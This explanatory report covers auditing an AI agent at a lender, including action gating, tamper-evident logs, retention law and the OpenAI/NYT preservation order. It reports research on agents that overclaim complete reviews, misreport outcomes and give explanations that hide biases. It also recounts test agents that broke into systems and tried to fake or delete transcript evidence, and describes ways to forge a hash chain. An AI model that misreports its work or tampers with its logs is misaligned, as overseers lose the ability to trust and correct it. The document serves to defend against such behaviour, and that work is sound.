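Checking each action before it runs adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, a program that intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Over 1,000 actions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, and 99% of the checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. If each of the lender's 1,000 daily requests involved 20 actions, the checks would add less than three minutes of computing a day in total. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for aiAuthZ, but that covers only the local decision, whereas the Aegis figure includes a network round trip.

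False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, the lender would have about 240 false alarms a day among 20,000 actions, and if they fell at random, about a fifth of requests would have at least one. Aegis looks for signs of risk in the text of an action, so a policy with exact limits, like version 7, might do much better. Because the test included only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, even for attacks of the same kinds.

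Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work correctly. Reddy and colleagues added four fixed rules to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any properly formed command, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. With the rules, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs found almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

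The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive. The test still shows that a better model attempted forbidden changes. The extra checks brought no improvement in a retail test where the tools already enforced most of the rules. The researchers wrote and tested their rules on the same set of tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

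### Rules that depend on meaning

The lender can sensibly require that its letters disclose nothing that identifies the customer, but no field in a proposal shows whether a letter complies. A program can search for names and account numbers, but it can't readily tell that "the nurse on Mill Lane with the triplets" identifies someone. Zhao gives almost the same rule as an example of one where compliance can't be determined even from complete records. Surapani and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an email has a valid recipient and format but contains customer data from a different task.

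The lender could replace the rule with a stricter one that a program can check. For example, it could require every letter to go to the address on the borrower's file and use an approved template, with blanks only for dates and amounts. This would keep the agent from adding unexpected details, but it would also prevent it from explaining an unusual decision in its own words.

Another method tracks the data instead of checking the wording. The software labels each piece of information with its source, keeps the label attached as the agent works, and blocks any action that would send labelled data to the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues favour this approach because it does not depend on the model's judgement. If the agent has read borrower B's file, the enforcement point can hold a letter to borrower A until someone has looked at it. It would also hold some letters that contain nothing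 from B's file, because a label shows only that the data might have influenced the letter.

The lender could instead ask a second model whether each letter identifies someone it shouldn't. Suppose one letter in 1,000 does, and the model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff would open about 20 harmless letters a day, and a harmful one would still go out roughly every 20 days. These rates are assumptions, and real ones depend heavily on whether the model is suited to the question it is given. When Kodathala gave the eight attack scenarios to a classifier that detects unsafe content, it flagged only four, because the others were unauthorised actions in ordinary language.

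*ActGov* (2026) limits the model to filling in particular fields, such as the kind of source a value came from, and fixed rules determine the decision. A person can then check each answer separately and see which one led to a block. The model can still fill in a field wrongly, and the rules will then use the wrong answer.

Templates probably suit the lender's 950 or so routine letters a day, with a person reading the rest. A judge model is more useful for choosing which letters that person reads than for approving letters on its own.

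### Legitimate exceptions

Strict rules block some actions that should be allowed. In a banking test, Kodathala allowed payments only to known recipients. The rule blocked seven attempts to do what an attacker wanted, but it also blocked a customer's legitimate first payment to someone new. The test was so small that this one payment lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded without the gateway either, so the test showed no measured gain in security from the rule.

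Rules can also be badly written. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage rule was right in only two of 42. When they removed rules one at a time from a set of five, only removing the cancellation rule made the agent less successful. The lender should therefore run a new policy on its 3,000 stored cases before release and count how often each rule blocks a deferral that staff approved.

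Even a well-written rule will apply to cases its author did not expect. After a flood, a borrower may need four months, which version 7 blocks. The lender could change the policy to hold requests for four to six months and block only longer ones. An authorized employee could then issue a single-use grant allowing four months on that loan, valid until the end of the day. The limit would still apply to everyone else. If such requests become common, the lender should change the rule and give the policy a new version number, because 50 exceptions a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours of staff time.

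The borrower still needs an answer when the enforcement point blocks a proposal. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. A simple remedy is to pass the request to an employee after a second block, with the reasons for both blocks.

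## What records make it possible to reconstruct a decision?

An enforcement point can stop a forbidden deferral, but the lender needs records to explain months later why a borrower did not get a permitted one. Suppose a borrower contests a March refusal in June. By then the provider may have replaced the model, the lender may be on version 9 of its policy, and the borrower's file will contain three more months of payments. The lender can therefore explain the refusal only from what it stored in March.

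### What to record

Suppose the borrower had asked for help with payments and sent two payslips. The agent proposed a six-month deferral, and the enforcement point blocked it under rule 1 of policy version 7. The agent then sent a refusal, although the borrower qualified for a three-month deferral. An employee could discover the mistake from a record like the following.

| What to record | Entry for this refusal | Question it answers |
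|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The borrower's message and both payslips, unedited, with time of arrival | Did the agent have the right documents? |
| Versions | Exact model version, instructions 12, policy 7 | Which software and rules produced the refusal? |
| Data retrieved | Loan age 26 months, no earlier deferral, $1,200 a month, read at 10:04 | What did the ledger show at the time? |
| Blocks and retries | Six-month proposal, blocked under rule 1; no second proposal | Did the agent try a shorter deferral? |
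| Actions and results | Full text of the refusal letter, delivered at 10:06 | What did the borrower receive? |
| Approvals | None required, none given | Did a person see the case? |
| Delegation | Borrower's session, deferral agent, document-reading agent | Which component did what, and for whom? |

Without the entry for the blocked proposal, the refusal looks like a finding that the borrower was ineligible, and the employee might spend an afternoon rechecking payslips. The lender should also store the values the agent read, because a link to the live file would show June's balance instead.

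*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype with a similar list of fields. It records the action the model proposed separately from the one that ran, which would reveal any change made in between. For an approval, it keeps the prompt the approver saw, so an investigator can at least establish what information that person had. The prototype adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of log per action. At 20,000 actions a day, that is about 10 megabytes, not counting the borrowers' documents, so storage is a poor reason to leave fields out.

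Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their design with a plain text log, so an established logging product might have done better than the text search.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

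Searching a log would take longer than reading the agent's summary of the case or asking it for one, but the summary can be wrong about what the agent did because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and compared each final report with the log of tool calls. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. A summary stating that the deferral agent "reviewed all documents"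 is therefore weak evidence that it opened the second payslip.

A report can also be wrong about the outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent the work to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking. The lender's equivalent would be a deferral entered on the wrong loan.

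Even an accurate summary omits most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. A summary is supposed to be short, but nobody could reconstruct a session from such a message. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The report may therefore be least useful when something unusual happened, which is when an investigator is most likely to need it.

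*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation of a model's decision faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they worked together. A plausible explanation can fail this test even if everything it says about the borrower is true.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on invented loan applications. They paired applications that differed in one respect and looked for changes in the decision that the model's written reasoning did not explain. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members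 of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Medical models have a similar weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes tests that removed the reasons a model had cited to see whether its answer depended on them. The answers depended on only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited. The rate was highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%. The paper recommends treating explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning.

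There is also evidence in favour of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. They used other models as the observers and measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

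If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.2. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37, and a model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for it. However, 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma with a principle against taking active measures, but took active measures when the sexes of the people involved were swapped.

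These findings are compatible because a bias of 3.7 points changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits it can still predict most of them. But such an explanation would be nearly useless in answering a complaint of religious discrimination, because it omits the factor in dispute.

The lender should therefore keep the explanation, labelled as text from the model, and use it to decide what to check. If the agent gave low income as the reason for a refusal, an employee could rerun the stored request 20 times with the original income and 20 times with a higher one. If the results barely differ, income probably was not the reason. This test requires the original input and model version. It shows how the agent tends to behave, but cannot prove what caused the decision in March.

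### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues divide the evidence needed for an audit into five dimensions. They argue that all five are necessary because a record can satisfy any four and still fail the fifth.

Action recoverability is whether an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. It is measured by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary details preserved for each one. If the lender logs every letter but not its text, it scores perfectly on the first measure but poorly on the second.

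Lifecycle coverage describes whether the record includes the stages around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers. The blocked six-month proposal falls into this category. A missing stage is ambiguous, since a log with no approval could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that records may need to mark the start and end of each stage explicitly, but they leave the problem open.

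Policy checkability is whether the record contains enough information to decide if the agent followed a rule. A check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable.

Responsibility attribution means tracing an action back from the component that carried it out to the person or organisation that started the task. Suppose the deferral agent sends the payslips to a second agent to read, and that agent uses another company's scanning service. A log that names only the scanning service would not show who chose to use it.

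Evidence integrity is protection against later changes to the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures.

The framework gives the lender no minimum standard for any dimension. Nian and colleagues have not used it for a complete audit of a live system, and their supporting experiments rely on their own tools.

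### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, it is impossible to determine from the log whether the rule was followed, however many other events were recorded.

Suppose the lender requires an employee to approve each held deferral before the ledger changes. Its log records the employee's name, the loan, the amount and the decision, but not the time of the approval. An auditor then cannot tell whether the employee approved the deferral before the ledger changed or only completed the paperwork afterwards. If the lender holds 40 deferrals each working day, the auditor cannot check whether employees followed the rule for any of the year's 10,000 held deferrals. The auditor also cannot check any other rule that depends on the approval time, such as one that makes approvals expire after an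 hour.

The lender cannot fix this in June because no analysis can recover a value that left no trace. Before launch, it should go through the operating policy, list the fields each rule needs, and check that a test case produces all of them. For version 7, those fields include the number of months, the loan's age, its earlier deferrals and the amount.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digital fingerprint, and the same data always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it. Suppose the lender logs three deferrals and, to keep the arithmetic easy, uses this toy function:

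fingerprint = remainder when (17 × previous fingerprint + amount) is divided by 997

| Entry | Amount | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | 0 | 406 |
| 2 | $1,150 | 406 | 76 |
| 3 | $3,600 | 76 | 904 |

For entry 2, 17 × 406 + 1,150 is 8,052, which leaves a remainder of 76. Entry 3 stores that 76.

Suppose somebody changes the amount in entry 2 to $1,510. An auditor who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets 436, but entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 76, so the auditor knows that something has changed.

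The toy function would be useless in practice, because adding exactly $997 to an amount leaves the fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers every character of an entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Because every character counts, writing "$2,400" in one system and "2400.00" in another gives different fingerprints, so the lender has to choose one format before computing them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats this step as part of the security design.

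A bare chain has two weaknesses that a better fingerprint calculation would not fix. First, it cannot reveal a change to the last entry, here entry 3, because no later entry contains the old fingerprint. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, the chain detected the change at nine and missed it at the last event. Second, a forger can recalculate everything that follows an edit. After changing the amount in entry 2 to $1,510, the forger can store that entry's new fingerprint, 436, in entry 3. Entry 3's own fingerprint then becomes 45, and the whole chain is consistent again.

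### Signatures, checkpoints and blockchains

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Signing each entry stops an outsider from rewriting the log, but any person or software with the secret key can rewrite the entries and sign them again. A signature made in June therefore would not show that the log had been unchanged since March.

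An outside checkpoint limits what the key holder can do. If the lender sends its latest fingerprint, 904, to its external auditor every evening, a rewritten log whose latest fingerprint is 45 will not match. The auditor needs no borrower data to check this. The lender can still alter entries made since the last checkpoint without detection, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering.

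Checkpoints also expose a fork, in which an organisation shows different versions of its log to different people. Each version can be a valid chain, so checking the chain alone may not reveal the fork. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forks, this check detected none, while comparison with fingerprints published earlier detected all ten.

They published those fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single participant can easily rewrite. At their projected fees, protecting the lender's five million actions a year in batches of 100 would cost about $115. A trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log can serve much the same purpose if the parties agree in advance to trust it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties have no such agreement. The lender already has an auditor and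 a regulator, so it probably doesn't need one. It might need one if its agent took instructions from an investor's agent and the two companies later disputed what those instructions were.

A fingerprint on a blockchain proves that a file existed in a particular form by a particular time. As Brömme points out, it does not prove that the file is true, that the stated author wrote it or that the log captured every event. If the agent's software records an approval that never happened and then publishes the record's fingerprint, the fingerprint will still match the false entry. If the lender loses the file, the lender cannot recover it from the fingerprint.

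### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between an unaltered log, whose entries nobody has changed, and a complete log, which has an entry for every relevant event. The phrase "tamper-proof log" tends to blur this distinction. Their hypothetical case of an agent that emails documents outside a firm shows why an unaltered log can still be incomplete.

The auditor tests the claim that, in March, the agent sent external emails with attachments only under grants that a person had already approved. The records contradict this claim if they establish at least one violation. They support it if they show that they include every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

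| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings only | Claim undecidable | They show that the agent could email anyone, but not what it sent |
| An email for which the agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway agree | This email complied | A person approved this recipient and file at 10:02:11, and delivery followed at 10:02:15 |
| The email to the press address, with a click in the chat window but no grant | Claim contradicted | The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant |
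| An email with no grant in any surviving record | This email undecidable | The firm lost the server's log for that hour |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log, where the agent's signed log has three | This email undecidable | Other people use the same account, so the agent may not have sent it |

The press email alone settles the claim. Without it, the claim would still be unsupported, because the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a grant and could not do so for the last two emails in the table. It would be a mistake to call the email from the lost hour a violation, since a person may well have approved it. The lost log is a separate failing that the auditor should report.

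In the case of the fourth email, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check. All three entries are authentic, and none contains any sign of another email.

Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that an agent's log alone can't confirm that every email it sent had a grant. The proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with grants, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the log is unaltered in both versions.

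An independent record, written by a component that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, can settle conflicting accounts of what the agent did. If every external email has to pass through a mail gateway run by another department, the gateway's log will show each one the agent sent. This works only if the gateway records accurately and nobody on the agent's side can alter its log.

The case is a teaching example, and no agent ran in it. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, so nobody knows how often auditors using it would reach the right verdict or how long a check would take. They propose a test in which researchers plant known violations, then delete records and re-sign the shortened log. The proof does not require such a test, but its value to the lender depends on a gateway that the agent cannot bypass.

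### An experiment with false logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness on real software. The program that runs an agent passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log as well. The researchers modified one such program, a coding tool called aider, to write false logs as it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. It also protected its log with a hash chain.

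The hash chain worked correctly but flagged none of the 28 faults, because nobody had changed the entries after the program wrote them. A second log, kept outside the program, revealed all 28.

The outside log recorded every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared it with the program's log. Anything that appeared only in the outside log had been left out of the program's log, and anything that appeared only in the program's log had been invented or altered.

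Planted faults of a known kind are an easy test. In a harder one, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set of runs, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions named in advance, mostly because the rules did not yet cover one harmless condition in every log format.

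Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. The best of three AI models identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The researchers had refined their alterations to make them hard to spot, so clumsier tampering might be easier to detect.

Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped messages for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked orderly. If the lender's software did the same, its log could omit the blocked six-month proposal.

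None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. The lender would therefore have to add an independent record, which matters more if an agent might interfere with its own log. Brömme recounts an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI test agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

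An outside log can also miss things. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result as the program's log. Only the record of processes, which included the test's failure code, showed that the test had failed. A lender that logs the messages to its model but not the changes to its ledger could be misled in the same way. The experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and most assumed that the organisation running the outside log was honest.

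### Matching the lender's records

The lender already has systems that could supply independent records. The enforcement point logs each proposal, the loan ledger logs each change, and the mail gateway logs each letter. These records are independent only if the team that runs the agent cannot edit them. If the same three engineers administer the agent and the enforcement point, the enforcement point's log is not independent of the agent's.

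Every action also needs a reference number that appears in all the logs, so that software can match the entries each night. Suppose the agent's log lists 800 deferrals for the day and the ledger shows 802 under the agent's identity. The totals differ by two, but matching the entries one by one might reveal four discrepancies: three deferrals that appear only in the ledger and one that appears only in the agent's log.

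The three extra deferrals could come from a logging fault, an action outside the normal route, or an employee using the agent's credentials. An employee should look at each before deciding whether to reverse it, since the borrower may have been entitled to the deferral. The missing deferral is more urgent if the approval letter has gone out. A nightly comparison lets the lender correct the ledger before charging a late fee.

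## How long should records be kept, and what must be erased?

Comparing logs every night catches some mistakes within a day, but many disputes begin much later. A borrower whom the agent refused a deferral in March might complain two years later, after learning that a colleague on the same pay got one. To answer the complaint, the lender would need the whole record of the refusal, including the payslips and the blocked proposal.

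The same record can do harm for as long as it exists. A thief could use the payslips to borrow in the customer's name. The log also contains the lender's exact eligibility limits, which would help a dishonest applicant, and the agent's instructions, which a competitor might copy. It also includes any password or server address that a tool returned. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts evidence, separate from their five dimensions, so a log can satisfy all five and still hold more than the lender should keep.

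### Minimum periods and late claims

The EU AI Act requires providers (Article 19, reproduced by AI Act Explorer) and deployers (Article 26(6), on the European Commission's page) of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Both articles also require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which for a 25-year mortgage could be much longer. Neither defines "appropriate", so a deployer that wants to save on storage will probably stop at six months. Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, so a bank's retention period depends on banking rules.

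Providers must keep design documents far longer. The software vendor Flux Point Studios points out that Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An investigator in 2033 might therefore have a full description of how an agent was built but no record of what it did.

The table applies several periods to a decision made on 1 March 2028, shortly after the EU duties begin. The rules come from different legal systems and would not all cover the same decision.

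| Rule | Period | End date |
|---|---|---|
| EU minimum for automatic logs | 6 months | 1 September 2028 |
| Complaint of job discrimination to the US federal agency | 180 days, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law | 28 August or 26 December 2028 |
| US record-keeping rule for refused consumer credit (Regulation B) | 25 months | 1 April 2030 |
| US lawsuit over credit discrimination (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | 5 years | 1 March 2033 |
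| French lawsuit over discrimination at work | 5 years from discovery | 1 March 2033 or later |

A job applicant in France could have four and a half years left to sue when the employer deletes the log of the rejection. Under US credit law, a lender may discard the file 35 months before the borrower's time to sue runs out.

Organisations also need old records to find the people they have harmed. Wells Fargo's error in attorneys' fees began in 2011 or earlier, and the bank learned of it in late 2013. Logs kept for only six months would have gone back to the middle of 2013, so the bank could not have used them to identify borrowers affected in the first two years.

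### The rule for US brokers

US securities firms work under a more detailed rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, they must keep their trading records and ledgers for six years, and business communications, along with any approvals of them, for three years. Both kinds of record must be easily accessible for the first two years. Firms must also keep each version of their compliance manual until three years after they stop using it. The lender could do the same with its operating policy, so that version 7 is still on file when a borrower contests a decision made under it.

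A firm that stores these records electronically can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or an ordinary database with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that the first option was once the only one. The audit trail must allow the firm to re-create the original record, so neither option lets a firm permanently erase anything before the retention period ends. The rule may change. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists broker record-keeping among the agency's plans.

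### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Once an organisation is in a lawsuit, or expects one, a litigation hold suspends routine deletion so that relevant records survive.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and for outputs that repeated them. Users' conversations could show how often that happened, but OpenAI was deleting some of them. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request to preserve everything and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told the court whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The software developer Simon Willison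 noted that this included temporary chats and the outputs of paying customers who used the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI appealed and, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. Some ChatGPT users also tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the case, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted*, a reposted news report.

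OpenAI's duty under the preservation order lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites.

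The parties then argued over what the surviving logs could prove. In January 2026 the court upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified conversations, according to *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). In March, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more. In their July request for sanctions, the Times and the other outlets in the case say the first version of the 20 million had 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and that Wang called it "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions.

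The outlets also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May order, had to replace more than a million of those selected for the sample, and compressed tens of billions of others into storage that nobody could search. OpenAI replied that the outlets were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

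The deletions matter because OpenAI now relies on the sample. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the sample's 20 million conversations. The publishers had argued early on that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. If so, a count from the surviving chats would be too low even if OpenAI drew the sample fairly. The court had not ruled on the publishers' summary-judgment motion by late October.

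The lender can make its own holds much narrower if it tags every record with a case number and a deletion date. When a borrower's lawyer writes, the lender can suspend deletion for that borrower and for the comparable cases needed for a discrimination claim. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it could not preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. The publishers dispute this. A company that can't search its records by subject may have to keep all of them.

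### The European duty to delete

The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but it leaves the GDPR almost entirely unaffected, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data that identifies people, including logs, only for as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The right to erasure also lets a person demand deletion, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or had no lawful basis to hold it.

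The lender can refuse to erase data that it needs for bringing or defending a legal claim, or that EU or national law requires it to keep. A borrower who needs the record for a legal claim can ask the lender to keep it but stop using it for anything else.

It is less clear how far a merely possible claim justifies keeping everyone's file. Keeping records of refusals for five years is easier to defend than keeping every document the agent opened for that long. A record's usefulness does not by itself justify keeping it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could not keep data on discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. SCHUFA had kept the data for three years, while the register kept it for six months.

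The exemption for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so neither Rule 17a-4 nor a New York court order qualifies. That may be why the October agreement left out European conversations.

### Keeping less for longer

The lender can set different retention periods for different parts of the log. The illustrative schedule below assumes that claims can be filed for five years, and adds three months because a claim filed on the last day takes time to reach the lender.

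| Age of the record | What the lender keeps | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | Everything, including technical logs | Staff working on the case |
| 6 months to 5 years and 3 months | For refusals, the borrower's documents, ledger values, blocked proposals, approvals and letter; for approvals, income, loan age and outcome without names | Two investigators, with a case number |
| Older | Date, outcome, policy version and fingerprints | Auditors |

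Approved borrowers rarely complain, but the lender has to keep their figures in some form because a discrimination claim involves comparing approved and refused applicants. The lender also needs to check the retention schedule against its policy. Deleting the time of each approval after six months, for example, would leave the same gap as never recording it.

Limiting who can open each type of record reduces the risk while the data exists. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the conversations it held under the court order. The lender could let its security staff see the technical logs but not the payslips, and let its investigators see the payslips but not the server addresses.

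Fingerprints let the lender delete a document and still recognise a copy. If a borrower produces a payslip in 2034, the lender can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. Short, predictable values can be guessed from their fingerprints. If the lender stores the fingerprint of a loan amount in whole dollars up to $10,000, anyone who obtains it can compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possible amounts in well under a second and find the match. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint prevents this, and if the lender later deletes that value, nobody can use the fingerprint.

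Deleting an encryption key erases records that are hard to reach, such as those in backups and unalterable storage. The lender encrypts each borrower's records with a separate key and stores the keys elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it deletes the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. The keys for a year's 250,000 requests would take up only about 8 megabytes. Deleting a key works only if no copy of it survives, and it doesn't affect payslips that an employee saved or emailed unencrypted. A litigation hold has to stop the deletion of keys as well as files.

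### What remains in a redacted log

Deleting entries from a hash chain would normally break it. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway avoids this because each entry's fingerprint covers the decision and a digest of the content, but not the encrypted content. When an entry passes its retention period, the gateway blanks the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds an entry that records the redaction. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets the same fingerprints as before.

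Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the gateway does not destroy any keys. It encrypts all entries under one master key, which it still needs for newer entries. If the lender has a backup from before the redaction, anyone with the master key can read the borrower's message in it. If each borrower had a separate key, the lender could destroy that key and make the backup copy of the message unreadable.

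If the lender had redacted its record of the March refusal in this way, an investigator could still tell that the agent proposed a deferral, when it did so, and that the enforcement point blocked it. But the investigator could no longer see the payslips, check whether the agent misread the borrower's income, or read the reasons in the letter. If the borrower had kept an unaltered copy of the message, its fingerprint could prove that the copy was genuine.

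The reason for a block is part of the decision, so the lender keeps it after erasing the content. In aiAuthZ, a reason can include details such as the name of the file the agent tried to open. The lender should therefore record "rule 3, earlier deferral" rather than "earlier deferral during cancer treatment".

### Records at the model supplier

If the lender uses another company's model, the supplier also receives the borrower's data and may delete its copy too early or keep it too long. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. It never logs them for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. The AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so the lender itself has to save each full request and reply at the time they are exchanged.

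In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could have been required to preserve borrowers' data from a lender on its ordinary API terms because of a court order in an unrelated lawsuit involving newspapers. Customers with zero retention were unaffected, but they had no supplier's copy to check their own logs against. Most lenders can reasonably accept this because the ledger and the mail gateway can provide independent records of what the agent did. The contract should still state how long the supplier keeps data and require the supplier to report any court order that extends that period.

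### Replaying an old decision

Providers tend to retire models within 12 to 18 months of release, so for most of a five-year claim period the lender could not rerun the request on the model that refused it. Kodathala's tests of 15 models had the same problem. The published archive contains the model identifiers and the raw requests and replies, so others can audit the runs but cannot repeat them on an unchanged model.

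The lender could still replay any part of the decision that ordinary code made. Given the stored loan age and number of months, version 7 of the policy will block a six-month proposal in 2033 as it did in 2028. This is another reason to put eligibility rules in code.

Rule 17a-4 offers a partial solution for the rest. Instead of storing certain reports on unusual account activity, brokers can reproduce them on request. If the software has changed, they may run the old data through the current system, as long as they explain each change that affected the result. The lender could likewise run the old request through its current model. That might help it decide what to offer the borrower now, but an approval from the new model would not explain why the old one rejected the request.

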